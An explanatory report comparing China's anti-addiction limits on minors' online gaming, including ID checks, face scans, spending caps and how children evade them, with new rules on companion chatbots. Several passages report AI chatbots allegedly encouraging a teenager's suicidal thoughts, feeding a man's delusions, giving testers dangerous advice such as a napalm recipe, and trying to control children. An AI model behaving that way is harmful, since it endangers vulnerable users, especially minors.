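# What China's limits on youth gaming predict about limits on companion chatbots

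## China's gaming limits and the case for limiting companion chatbots

Since September 2021, China has required online game companies to shut out players under 18 except from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Milder limits date back to 2007. In July 2026 the government turned to companion chatbots, AI systems that keep up a human-like persona and a continuing emotional exchange with their users. Its new Interim Measures (the 2026 Measures) bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). California and New York have also passed laws on AI companions. China's gaming limits are the longest-running national attempt to restrict minors' use of a digital product, so their results may help predict the effects of limits on companion chatbots.

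The gaming limits have lasted long enough for researchers to measure their effects on playing time, schoolwork and health. Rules on companion chatbots are too new for such studies. California's governor signed the state's law only in October 2025.

### Two decades of gaming rules

China's first major restriction on video games came in 2000, when the government banned consoles such as Sony's PlayStation as a bad influence on children. Players moved to online games, which were just starting to boom, as Fortune (2021) recounted. In August 2005 the General Administration of Press and Publication, the agency then in charge of games, announced an "anti-fatigue" system. After three consecutive hours of play a character would lose half its ability, and after five hours it would drop to the lowest level, the South China Morning Post reported.

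A version aimed at minors became compulsory nationwide in 2007. In a notice that April, the General Administration of Press and Publication (2007) and seven other official bodies gave companies until 16 July to add the system to every online game, along with a scheme for checking players' real names. According to Martin (2007), in *Chinese government to regulate amount of gameplay*, players under 18 would get a warning after three hours and then earn half the usual points for two hours. The economist Zhejian Wang writes in *Restricting Video Games in China* that minors faced no specific time limits before 2019. That is true of hard limits, since the 2007 system made long sessions less rewarding but let children keep playing.

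The 2019 rule replaced the penalty with a cut-off. The National Press and Publication Administration, the press regulator (listed under its older initials as SAPPRFT, 2019), told companies to stop serving minors between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. and to allow them at most 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. It also barred children under 8 from spending money and capped monthly spending at 200 yuan for those aged 8 to 15 and 400 yuan for 16- and 17-year-olds. The regulator's stated reason was that excessive play and spending were harming minors' studies and daily lives. An official explained in Xinhua's *Clarifications on “Notice on Preventing Minors from Addiction to Online Games”* (2019) that the regulator had set the hours by working out how much time children have left in a day after sleep, study, meals and sport.

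Less than two years later the regulator decided this was too generous. In the summer of 2021 a state-run newspaper compared online games to opium, and the share price of China's biggest game company fell sharply, according to the World Economic Forum's *What's behind China's video game restrictions?* (2021). The National Press and Publication Administration's *Notice of the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio and Television* (2021) set out the 2021 rule on 30 August. Besides setting the single evening hour, the regulator abolished the one-hour guest mode that had let people try a game without registering. A minor's allowance in an ordinary week fell from ten and a half hours to three.

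*Stricter limits on minors' online gaming* (Li, 2021) reports the reasons the regulator gave to the state news agency. Many parents had found the 2019 limits too loose. Officials expected that less gaming would steer children towards exercise and social activities, which they considered better for study and health. They still allowed one hour because some teachers and parents accepted moderate play, especially of sports, programming and chess games. The rule did not cover offline games, which were left to families. The hours have not changed since. NetEase Games, one of China's largest game companies, let minors log in only from 8 to 9 p.m., Friday to Sunday, in its schedule for the 2026 summer holidays (*网易游戏公布2026年暑期未成年人游戏限玩日历*, 2026).

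Wang cites an estimate that the 2021 rule directly affected around 107 million young gamers. Fortune reported a count by the market research firm Niko Partners of 727 million Chinese gamers, 15% of them under 18, which works out at a similar 109 million. Niko Partners' *China's three hour rule for young gamers, one year later* gives a peak of 122 million youth gamers in 2020 and 82.6 million in 2022, so the total depends on the year and probably on who counts as a gamer. Limits on AI services could affect more children, since China had over 200 million internet users aged 6 to 19 at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China drafts guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* (2026), although that age band includes some adults.

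### What companion chatbots are, and how many minors use them

The best-known companion chatbots are Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. Users role-play with them, confide in them or just chat. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Australia's online safety regulator, distinguishes them from general-purpose assistants by how they are marketed. Companies promote companions as a source of friendship, emotional support or romance, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini as tools for tasks and learning. The two are harder to tell apart in use, because both now remember their users, adapt to them and talk in a human-like way.

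This makes it hard to say how many minors use a companion. Four recent surveys give answers that seem to conflict at first. The highest figure comes from a 2025 survey of American teenagers, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for families. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 what they did with chatbots of any kind. A year after its first survey, Common Sense Media put similar questions to 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Herbert and colleagues surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17.

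| Survey | Fieldwork | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, US teenagers | 2025 | Ever used an "AI companion", broadly described | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues, US, 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | Used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues, US, 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, US, 9–17 | March 2026 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users, about 32% of all |
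| Herbert and colleagues, Australia, 10–17 | Feb–March 2026 | Ever used a product marketed as a companion | 8% |
| Herbert and colleagues, Australia, 10–17 | Feb–March 2026 | Used an assistant for personal or social purposes | 50% of assistant users, about 39% of all |

Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between 72% and 8%. Common Sense Media described companions to respondents as "digital friends or characters", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), and a teenager could apply that description to an ordinary assistant. The Australian researchers gave children a list of named products and decided for themselves which ones were companions. They warn that children may underreport companion use out of embarrassment or to hide it from a parent, and that the sample came from an online panel. So 8% could be too low, though hardly by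 enough to reach 72%. Only 4% had used a companion in the previous four weeks.

Among American children who use AI, 37% have talked to it about feelings or problems, but only 13% do so at least once a week.

The last two rows of the table matter most for designing a limit. About five times as many Australian children had used an assistant for personal or social purposes as had used a companion at all. The assistant users were more likely to want advice, for instance about their health, while the companion users more often role-played, flirted or hung out. But similar shares of both groups, 20% and 23%, had talked about their feelings or the challenges in their lives.

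In China, too, children spent part of the 2026 summer holidays chatting to AI for company. People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, covered the worry about over-reliance in *AI成为未成年人“聊天搭子”，如何引导* (2026).

### The harms behind the calls for limits

A teenager's suicide in Florida did more than any survey to start the debate. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that he had become deeply attached to an AI character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes that lawsuit, which ended in a settlement, and another over ChatGPT, which allegedly fed the delusions of a Connecticut man who murdered his mother and then killed himself. The ChatGPT case involved an adult and a general-purpose assistant. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry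 into how leading chatbots affect children.

Singer and Sheehan write that no incident in China had received comparable publicity by early 2026, but that people in Chinese policy circles often cited the Character.AI case. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body included addiction to and dependence on human-like AI in its list of risks. The rules that regulators then drafted for such services were the first to apply China's anti-addiction toolkit, built for games and the internet, to AI.

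Common Sense Media tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika and easily obtained sexual material, offensive stereotypes and dangerous advice, including a recipe for napalm. It concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions, according to the California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. Because the testers were looking for bad answers, their results do not show how often children encounter them. Herbert and colleagues come closer to measuring that. Among the Australian children who had used an assistant or a companion, 20% reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction, 13% said the chatbot had tried to control them in some way, and 6% said it had given them harmful advice. Since nearly all these children used assistants and few used companions, the figures mostly describe assistants.

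The third worry, dependence, is the closest to the old worry about games. One in five American children who use AI told Common Sense Media that a month without it would be hard, as did 42% of daily users. Daily users were also lonelier, with 54% feeling lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of children who used AI less than monthly or never. Common Sense Media notes that a single survey cannot show whether AI makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI. The Australian data suggest that vulnerable children are more likely to seek out companions. Of those with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used one, compared with 7% of children without a disability. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, while 85% knew about the use of an assistant.

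### What a limit depends on

Whatever the product, a limit on minors' use works only if governments and companies get through five steps.

1. Lawmakers decide which services the limit covers. For games this was fairly easy, since companies already needed a licence and the regulator could threaten to revoke it. Companion chatbots have no such clear edge. Singer and Sheehan noted that China's draft definition of human-like AI could fit nearly every public chatbot. A narrow definition that catches only products marketed as companions would miss most of the personal conversations that Australian children reported.

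2. Companies recognise which users are minors. Chinese games rely on real-name verification, a check of the player's name and identity number against a state register. Companion services have asked for much less. In March 2026 eSafety, the Australian regulator, criticised four of them for relying mainly on the age that users declare at sign-up. Some 2% of Australian children had used a companion whose own terms of use reserve it for adults.

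3. Companies apply the limit to the users they have recognised. This can mean a penalty, as in 2007, or an automatic log-out, as since 2019. For a chatbot it can also mean a minor mode, a restricted version of the service, or no access at all.

4. Companies and parents prevent evasion, meaning that minors go on using the restricted service, typically under an adult's identity. By 2021 some Chinese minors were playing with their parents' details or with adult identities that they had bought, as Li reported.

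5. Governments avoid substitution, a move to some other product that the limit does not reach. The console ban of 2000 failed here. It kept PlayStations out of the shops, and the players went online.

Each gap in enforcement further weakens a limit. Even the strictest limit has no effect on a minor whom the company mistakes for an adult, and a perfect age check does little if the minor can have the same conversation in an app the law doesn't cover.

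Even a limit that succeeds at all five steps may not improve minors' lives. Wang compared Chinese minors with slightly older teenagers before and after the 2021 rule and found that it cut minors' daily internet use by 56 minutes. He found no measurable gain in study effort, grades or health, and minors rated their own well-being slightly lower. The regulator had counted on minors spending the freed time on exercise and friends, but the rule could not ensure that they would.

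It is unclear whom children would talk to if companion chatbots were limited. Most American children would already take a personal problem to a person first, 56% to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend, while 5% would go to a chatbot. But among children who often feel lonely, 14% would go to a chatbot first. Those children would lose the most from a limit, which could help or harm them depending on whether they have anyone else to talk to.

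## How Chinese games identify minors and cut off their play

When someone plays an online game in China, a state system checks their name and identity number and gives the game company their date of birth. If the player is a minor, the company tracks their playing time, caps their spending and logs them out when their time is up. The largest companies also scan faces, because a valid identity number does not prove who is playing. A limit on companion chatbots would need some version of each of these steps.

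### One login from start to finish

To identify minors, Chinese games ask new players for a name and an 18-digit identity number before they can play. Some players skip this step because Tencent, NetEase and other large publishers let them log in through a social media account such as WeChat, which already holds their identity details (Bao, 2024, *The Impact of the 2021 Notice on Online Mobile Games*, a thesis at NYU Shanghai).

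The company encrypts the name and number and sends them to the state's real-name system. The information centre of the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department runs this system and set the format of the exchange in a specification for programmers, 机关服务中心（信息中心）'s *网络游戏防沉迷实名认证系统接口对接技术规范* (2021). The system should answer "passed", "failed" or "pending" in about 0.3 seconds. If the answer is "passed", the company also receives a 38-character code unique to that person. The first six characters are the person's date of birth, written in base 26 (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to p). The specification's sample code begins with 1hpfml, which converts to 20100101, or 1 January 2010.

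The company can now work out that the player is 14, and it marks the account as a minor's. *网络游戏防沉迷实名认证系统用户操作手册* (2021), a manual for companies from 中宣部机关服务中心（信息中心）, explains that the state's system does not control playing time or tell a company how long someone has played. The company therefore has to track the time itself. It turns the player away at 7:50 p.m., opens the game at 8 and logs the player out at 9.

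The next permitted hour starts at 8 p.m. on Saturday. After Sunday's hour, the player has to wait almost five days unless a public holiday falls in between. School holidays change little. Tencent allowed minors 15 hours of play in 32 days in its calendar for the 2025 winter break, according to TechNode's *Tencent limits minors to 15 hours of gaming during 2025 winter break* (2025).

The company also reports every log-in and log-out to the state system, normally within three minutes. Players often close the app without logging out, so in many mobile games the app sends the server a regular signal, and the server treats the player as gone when the signal stops. The centre accepted an error of five minutes for this method in *网络游戏防沉迷实名认证系统用户手册*, a question-and-answer guide for game companies.

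Playing time is counted per person, so a minor with three accounts under one identity number gets one allowance, which covers all of a platform's games. At the time of the guide, though, each platform counted time separately, and the centre only planned to add it up across platforms. Under the 2019 rule, a minor could therefore, in principle, play for 90 minutes on one company's platform and another 90 on a rival's. The 2021 rule closed this gap without new technology by giving every minor the same fixed hour. To enforce it, a company needs to know only the player's age and the time of day, whereas a daily allowance would also require knowing how long the player had played elsewhere.

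### Guests, foreigners and pending checks

The state system cannot always return a result at once, because it keeps some identity records in slower storage. The company then has 48 hours to collect the result. Until it arrives, the player may register, play and pay, and the centre lets companies lift the minors' limits. Play also continues if the state system breaks down. The centre describes pending cases as rare, so this gap is probably small, but it shows that the state chose to let some minors through rather than lock adults out.

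A player who fails the check must enter new details or cannot play. The centre tells companies to create their own controls for people who fail repeatedly, and it keeps statistics on each company's success rate.

The automatic check works only for mainland identity cards. Players from Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan or abroad have to send the company a photo of their identity document and another of themselves holding it, and the company keeps both.

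The 2021 rule abolished the one-hour guest mode, which had let people try a game without identifying themselves. Under the National Press and Publication Administration's 2019 notice, guests could not make payments, and companies had to wait 15 days before offering another trial on the same device. Companies reported guests to the state under a device code. A child could presumably have moved from one company's trial to the next. Now even adults have to identify themselves before trying a game.

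The greater weakness is that the check does not confirm that the person typing a name and number is their owner, only that the two belong together. The centre also does not limit how often someone can use the same identity number, in one game or several. If the 14-year-old types in a parent's details, the company receives the parent's code with the parent's date of birth and treats the child as an adult.

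Some games did not ask for an identity number. Bao found that *Kingdom Rush Frontiers*, by a Uruguayan studio, asked only for a date of birth, which a child can easily make up.

### Spending caps and refund disputes

The 2019 rule's monthly spending caps came with a limit on each single payment, and the 2021 rule left both unchanged.

| Age | Most in one payment | Most in one month |
|---|---|---|
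| Under 8 | No payments | No payments |
| 8 to 15 | 50 yuan | 200 yuan |
| 16 and 17 | 100 yuan | 400 yuan |

The caps apply to each company separately. A 15-year-old who plays games from three companies may spend up to 600 yuan a month.

A child can spend much more than this if the company has not recognised the child as a minor or does not apply the cap. Both failures lead to disputes over refunds. The Beijing Internet Court's *案例丨游戏平台未成年人实名认证机制落实不到位需担责* (2026) describes a child who spent more than 100,000 yuan on a game on their mother's phone. At 400 yuan a month, the highest cap for any minor, that would take over 20 years. The company had recognised the player as a minor but took no effective action on the account. It also prompted the player to "edit identity information" without asking for a parent's approval, so the child could replace the details that had identified them as a minor.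 The parents sued for a full refund.

The phone belonged to an adult, so the court first had to establish who had made the payments. It concluded that the child had, based on the game's content, the times of the payments and the pattern of use. Under Chinese law a child of that age can make only contracts that suit their age and understanding, unless a parent approves. The parents had not approved, so the court declared the contract void. It found the company seriously at fault for its lax identity checks and ordered it to refund part of the money. The state's guide had warned companies in general terms about changes to a verified identity like this one, on the grounds that most such requests involve traded accounts or false details.

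Few families will want to go to court over a smaller sum. They can ask the company for a refund first, and this had become somewhat easier by 2022, when a research institute at the Southern Finance media group tested 20 mobile games and found that most had a direct channel for refund requests (南方财经全媒体集团合规科技研究院, *20款手游未成年人保护机制测评（2022）*).

### Face checks on adult accounts

Tencent began testing face recognition in Beijing and Shenzhen in late 2018. In July 2021 it introduced a check called "Midnight Patrol" in more than 60 games, including its biggest, *Honor of Kings*. Sixth Tone's *Tencent Deploys Facial Recognition to Detect Minors Gaming at Night* reports that if an account had been used for a certain time between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., Tencent asked the player for a face scan and compared it with data from the public security system. According to a Beijing Daily passage quoted in HKU's *midnight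 patrol” 「零點巡航」*, the check targeted accounts in adults' names. Tencent treated anyone who refused or failed the scan as a minor and logged them out.

The face check blocks players in doubtful cases, while the identity check lets them in. Tencent could be strict with face checks because it scanned only suspicious accounts, and a wrongly suspected adult could clear up the mistake by looking into the camera.

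The trigger missed many children. A mother in Jiangsu province told Sixth Tone that she let her seven-year-old play *Honor of Kings* on her account for about half an hour, once or twice a week. If the child played in the afternoon, a night-time check would not detect it. The mother still welcomed the face scans because she thought real-name checks could not keep children out.

The law did not require Tencent to do any of this. The regulator's 2021 notice did not explicitly require face recognition (Xiao, 2021, *People's Republic of China Legal Update*).

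In the summer of 2024 Tencent added a check called "Bomb Lock" for accounts that it suspects of being rented out. It keeps a database of risky accounts, and when it flags one, the player has three minutes to pass an identity check on the device in use before Tencent restricts the account. The short deadline makes sense because the owner of a rented account is usually somewhere else. Tencent said in January 2025 that it had used Bomb Lock more than eight million times, or roughly 40,000 times a day. Judging how well the check works would require knowing how many players failed it and how many of those were under 18.

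Children also get adults to pass the face scan for them. Tencent's measures for the summer of 2026 target this practice, according to 紫牛新闻's *腾讯游戏发布2026暑期未保专项，升级AI双引擎防沉迷模式* (2026). Software now grades each player's risk from their behaviour during the game. Besides scanning the player's face, Tencent can analyse their voice, estimate their age and look for signs that someone else is taking the test.

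Parents can do some of the checking themselves through Tencent's parental service, which lets them look up accounts in their own name, block certain hours and send a face check to an account. In 2026 Tencent added a chatbot that takes typed requests for these tasks, because many parents had never worked out the menus. According to 21世纪经济报道's *20款手游未保机制测评* (2026), Tencent's tool can also automatically manage the number of accounts, playing time and spending under a parent's name.

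Outside reporters rate the controls less favorably than Tencent does. In July 2026 a father sued four game companies for 10 yuan after his 18-year-old son, who was addicted to games, overdosed on medicine. 华龙网's *18岁儿子沉迷游戏吞下18粒退烧药，父亲诉四大游戏公司索赔10元* (2026) reported that adult accounts were sold freely online and that face checks existed in name only.

### What Tencent reports about minors

Tencent is the main source of company figures on minors. Its *Announcement of the Results* (2021) compares September 2021, the first month of the 2021 rule, with September 2020.

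| Minors' share of Tencent's domestic games | September 2020 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Playing time | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Gross receipts | 4.8% | 1.1% |

If adults played as much in both months, minors' playing time fell by about 90%. Tencent reported a 92% drop between the third quarters of 2021 and 2022, according to The Block's *Tencent international gaming revenue increases while domestic earnings fall* (2022). The two figures are consistent, although the 2021 rule applied throughout the 2022 quarter but only in September of the 2021 quarter.

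Minors' spending fell less steeply than their playing time, probably because the 2021 rule cut their permitted hours but not their spending caps. In September 2020 they paid less per hour than the average player, and a year later they paid over one and a half times as much.

In both sets of figures, Tencent counts as minors only the players it has recognised as such, so a child's play on a parent's account is added to the adults' total. The company said that it had improved its screening for misused accounts in 2021, but it did not publish an estimate of how many it missed. The figures are therefore good evidence that the cut-off works on recognised minors, but weak evidence of how much children play altogether, which researchers have tried to measure in other ways.

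### Why companies comply

Chinese companies cannot run an online game without the government's approval. Until 2018 the press regulator and the culture ministry jointly supervised games. A government reorganisation that year gave the press regulator sole charge, according to 许, 何 and colleagues (2023), in *万流归海 新章重塑*, an analysis by the law firm Han Kun. The press regulator now both approves new games and sets the hours when minors can play. In its 2019 notice it made the limits a condition for operating any online game and threatened to have the licences of serious offenders revoked. Games that did not connect to the real-name system had to shut down.

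The government has also twice stopped approving new games. The first freeze came in 2018. Tencent's net income fell 32% to 14.2 billion yuan in the last quarter of that year, though Chen (2019), in *Tencent Profit Plummets After China’s Gaming-Approval Freeze*, attributes part of the drop to investment write-downs and heavy spending on other businesses. The second freeze began around the time of the 2021 rule. By November 2021, the government had approved no new games since August, and Tencent had just reported its slowest quarterly growth since going public in 2004, according to NDTV. A freeze affects companies whether or not they follow the rules, so it is a poor punishment for breaking a particular rule, but it shows every company how much of its income depends on the regulator.

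The Minors Protection Law, revised in 2020, forbids game companies to serve minors between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. If a violator has earned at least 1 million yuan illegally, the authorities can fine it one to ten times that amount. Otherwise the fine is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. Responsible managers are fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and in serious cases the authorities can suspend the business or revoke its licence.

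One of these fines followed an inspection in Xiamen. Between 10:30 and 11:05 p.m. on 18 April 2023, officials remotely tested an app that offered games from many developers and found that minors' accounts could play and pay in three of the games. The company had built an anti-addiction system but had not put it into effect. 厦门市文化市场综合执法支队's *厦门某网络公司在每日二十二时至次日八时向未成年人提供网络游戏服务案* records fines of 100,000 yuan for the company and 10,000 yuan for its legal representative, the lowest amounts the law allows.

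The time of the test also matters because the officials based the fine on the law's night-time ban. The rule limiting play to a single evening hour comes from a 2021 notice in which the regulator, the National Press and Publication Administration, also told local offices to inspect companies more often. A government regulation on protecting minors online, in force since 2024, has added more detailed duties on addiction, personal data and platform responsibilities.

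A fine like Xiamen's would be trivial for Tencent, which made a profit of 40 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2021 alone, and its licences are worth far more than that fine. Compliance also costs it little revenue, since players under 16 brought in only 2.6% of its receipts from games in China in the second quarter of 2021, and those under 12 just 0.3%. Its domestic games revenue still grew by 5% in the third quarter, though the new rule covered only the last month of it. Tencent was also working to build its relationship with the government, and it had already tightened its own limits in early August 2021, before the new rule came out. Xiao thinks this came too late to prevent stricter rules.

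Xiao also suggested that some companies should give up on minors entirely, because checking and restricting them could cost more than they bring in. A company that refuses all minors doesn't have to enforce the evening hour or spending caps. By 2022 enough games were excluding minors that the Southern Finance researchers asked whether the practice went too far. The limits gave companies little reason to build something suitable for children, and the researchers found that only one of the 20 games they studied, *Minecraft*, offered minors a noticeably different version.

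### Large companies and small ones

A concentrated market makes the regulator's work easier. Tencent alone had nearly 55% of China's games market in the first half of 2020, according to market research cited by Sixth Tone, so the regulator can cover about half the market by watching one company closely. Tencent and NetEase also had experience with identity checks. Both ran their own before the state system started, some with face recognition, according to Borak in *China's real name verification system for games to launch nationwide by September*.

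Small developers can manage the basic identity check. The state doesn't charge for it, and a platform with a thousand games needs to set up the connection only once. App stores run by phone makers such as Huawei often check the player's identity on the developer's behalf, leaving the developer to report the log-ins. Face scans, databases of risky accounts and software that grades players' behaviour are harder for them because these take staff, money and large amounts of data on players.

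In July 2026 a laboratory director at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, said that protection was concentrated in the biggest platforms and that oversight of small and medium-sized apps was thin. According to the director, some smaller companies complied only on the surface because following the rules cost them more than breaking them. The director was presenting the institute's own alternative (未来网, *信通院发布“智瞳守护”2.0方案 助力破解传统网络游戏防沉迷治理难题*, 2026), and so had a reason to dwell on the faults of the current system. Still, the Xiamen company with its unused anti-addiction system fits the description well.

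Some operators run games without a licence, so the threat of losing one does not deter them. 厦门市文化市场综合执法支队's *张某未经批准擅自上网出版网络游戏案* describes a man who downloaded a foreign flying game, translated and renamed it, and ran it from January 2023 on a rented cloud server. He had no licence and no anti-addiction system, and players signed up by messaging him. Officials examined his website only in October 2024, after a tip from the culture ministry. They write that such cases are hard to spot because the games have so few players.

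This limits what other regulators can copy. A government that does not approve chatbots one by one cannot deny approval to a company that ignores its rules. It would have to rely on fines or lawsuits, which have so far been the weaker part of China's system.

### What the state and the companies know about players

China identifies minors by checking the identity of every player. About 15% of Chinese gamers are under 18, according to Niko Partners, so the state identifies between five and six adults for every minor. Companies also report when adults log in and out, although adults face no time limit.

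The Central Propaganda Department's information centre receives a record of when each identified player starts and stops playing, in every connected game. Each person keeps the same code at every company, and nobody can delete or reset it, so the centre could assemble a person's gaming history across the industry. Companies cannot look up the records they have sent. The state does not need these records to enforce the evening hour, since the companies do that themselves. The centre cites the revised Minors Protection Law to justify the collection, and its manual lists analysis of playing time among the system's purposes.

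Companies themselves store sensitive data, including players' real names and identity numbers and the identity photos of players from outside the mainland. The 2019 notice forbids them to use the names and numbers for other purposes. Face scans and voice analysis add biometric data. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. But the laboratory director warned that firm controls are still lacking on how companies store minors' data in the cloud and pass it between platforms, creating a serious risk of leaks.

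The institute proposes to move the check onto the phone. A parent would authorise the child's use, and the device would recognise the player without an internet connection, so less data would leave the phone. In July 2026 the institute was still preparing to extend its trials. Chinese regulators can already use the identity system as they decide how companion apps should recognise minors. A country without one would have to either build a similar system, with the same records on adults, or accept a less certain check.

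## How minors get round the gaming limits

Most minors who get round China's gaming limits use a relative's identity. Fewer rent or buy an adult's account, and some play on foreign platforms or in games that do not enforce the limits. Survey estimates of the share of young players who evade the limits range from 15% to 77%, depending on whom the researchers asked, when they asked and what they counted.

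### A relative's identity

The state system checks only that a name and an identity number match, so a child can pass for free by entering a parent's details. The company then treats the child as an adult, so the three-hour limit, the ban on night-time play and the monthly spending caps no longer apply.

Some children take a parent's identity card without asking, and others press their parents until they hand it over, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's tighter video game restrictions spring few leaks* (2021). Children can also use another relative's card. A Henan father who sued four game companies in 2026 said that his son had signed up with his sister's. 华龙网 reported that the son had averaged 2.44 hours a day on one platform since March 2024, when he was 16. That is about 17 hours a week, and for most of that period the law allowed him three. The father had worked away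 from home for years and realised how much his son played only after moving back.

A face check can stop a child who has only an adult's ID card, but an adult can pass the scan for the child, knowingly or not. *Parents help children dodge time limits on online games* (Zhao, 2024) describes a middle school student in Guizhou province who got his parents to scan their faces by giving them a false reason. Wang Yufen, a Beijing grandmother whose two granddaughters play under her identity, told Zhao that some companies do not ask for a face scan.

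Nothing in the rules stops a parent from giving a child an adult account, according to Daniel Ahmad, a Niko Partners analyst cited in Techdirt's *China's New Youth Online Gaming Restrictions Birth Underground Workaround Industry* (2021). Courts get involved mainly when a family wants a refund. China Daily's *Gaming service ordered to refund money spent by boy* (2024) reports that a Beijing court ordered a company to return most of the more than 130,000 yuan a boy had spent in 30 days under his mother's identity.

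### Rented and bought accounts

Minors can get past the identity check by renting or buying an account that an adult has already verified. Within weeks of the 2021 rule, sellers on the shopping site Taobao were renting out such accounts for as little as 3 yuan (about $0.47) an hour or 30 yuan a day, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Close Loophole That Lets Kids Beat Online Gaming Limits* (2021). Ge's *Game account rental businesses prosper under 3-hour playtime restrictions for minors* reports hourly prices of 2 to 40 yuan. Buying an account cost 500 to 2,000 yuan, China Daily reported. At the cheapest rates, a child could rent ten extra hours a week for 20 or 30 yuan, but even the lowest purchase price was more than twice the 200 yuan that a 14-year-old may spend with one game company in a month.

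Some children pay to get round the limits and get nothing in return. Police in Hunan province caught a group that ran a fake website promising unlimited play for a one-off fee of 10 to 50 yuan. Nearly 3,000 minors lost a total of more than 86,000 yuan, or about 29 yuan each (Sixth Tone, 2021).

Some children buy an account after their parents cut off the one they were using. In September 2025, a 13-year-old girl in Ningbo used her mother's identity to join an adults-only virtual-romance game, and spent over 7,000 yuan in three months. When her mother took control of the account, the girl bought one that somebody else had verified. 央视新闻's *13岁女孩沉迷乙游充值近3万，抽卡“氪金”如何一步步困住孩子* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, also found sellers who promised compensation if the game company blocked an account. One seller told the reporter that nobody would check the buyer's age.

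Companies have used face checks and lawsuits against the trade in game accounts. By September 2021 Tencent had sued or sent letters to more than 20 account-trading platforms, and that month a court issued the first ban on rental services for *Honor of Kings*. A Shenzhen court later awarded Tencent 300,000 yuan from a rental platform, a tenth of what it had asked for, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Receives $46,906 in Lawsuit with Game Account Rental Platform* (2021).

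A Ningbo court went further in a case that 俞 and 钟 (2026) reported. The operator of Bilibili, a video site that also distributes more than 500 games, sued a company selling accounts for over 20 of them. Some of the listings had drawn more than 500,000 orders, and the seller also helped underage buyers get past the phone check. The court awarded 800,000 yuan of the 5 million that Bilibili's operator sought. Both courts found unfair competition, so the damages went to the game company, but the Ningbo judges did count the harm to minors against the seller.

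Police have also acted against people who rent accounts to minors. After a parent in Nanjing complained that a child was playing all day, police found four online shops renting accounts to students. They detained ten people, who had earned more than 3 million yuan, mostly from minors, according to China Daily's *10 detained for renting gaming accounts* (2021). The ten had bought other people's personal details in bulk and found ways to bypass face recognition.

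The cyberspace regulator started a campaign against account sellers in October 2021. In a model case, the Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026), China's top prosecution office, told prosecutors to press regulators to act when platforms rent or sell accounts to minors.

The trade has nevertheless survived. In September 2021 Ge counted more than 20,000 transactions a month at each of the ten busiest sellers. Nearly two years later, China Daily's *Efforts sought to curb minors' online addiction* (2023) found some sellers renting out accounts more than 100,000 times a month. In July 2026 a reporter for 极目新闻 searched one app store and found dozens of apps for trading or renting accounts (article republished by 华龙网). These counts do not separate children from adults, who also pay for accounts with rare characters or high rankings.

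### Foreign platforms and games that do not enforce the rule

A child who plays on a foreign server or through a foreign app store avoids China's identity check, because the foreign company has no connection to the state system. The main drawback is inconvenience. Many foreign games require knowing another language, and reaching them may take software that often fails or exposes the user to other risks. Some of the young people interviewed for *A Study of China's Censorship and Its Evasion* (Feng, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) worried about their privacy or came across undesirable material while looking for such software.

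The same researchers surveyed 2,415 adults who had played online games as minors. About 15% had played on an international platform (34% of the men and 4% of the women). The main obstacle to using these platforms was China's general filtering of foreign websites, which the state did not introduce to limit children's play.

Children can play domestic games that ignore the rule at no extra cost, although they have fewer to choose from and their friends may be playing elsewhere. They have no check to get past, because the company either never applies one or, like the platform that officials fined in Xiamen, has one only on paper. Some esports training centres also help minors get round the limits. Zhang Yibo, who runs a media centre for the state-backed People's Electronic Sports, told China Daily in 2021 that many centres were doing this for trainees who had no prospect of turning professional.

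The rule does not cover offline games, so children can play them without using an adult's identity. Fortune's *Can China stop people from gaming* (2021) predicted that some children would substitute them for online games.

### What heavy gamers told researchers

Three months after the 2021 rule took effect, Zhou, Liao and colleagues asked children what they did when they wanted to play but the game was restricted (*Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, 2024). Teachers the researchers knew told 2,846 pupils about the survey. The researchers then selected 430 respondents aged 9 to 18 who had played for at least two hours a day before the rule. These children had averaged three and a half hours a day, though the largest study of the limits set a higher threshold for heavy play, at four hours a day. Their average age was just under 13, and 69% were boys.

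The children could tick several answers from a list based on interviews with 48 young gamers. About 14% used a family member's identity and 3% rented an account. Seven children did both. The researchers counted the 84.7% who did neither as complying. The most common response was to watch short videos, which 59% did, while 23% played other games that had no limit. The list did not distinguish offline games from online ones that broke the rule, so some of that 23% may also have been evading the limits.

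Among rural children, 21% used a relative's identity or a rented account to get round the limits, compared with 11% of urban children. After adjusting for the other factors, an urban child's odds of doing so were 0.43 times a rural child's. The researchers suggest this is because rural parents supervise internet use less closely and villages offer children less to do.

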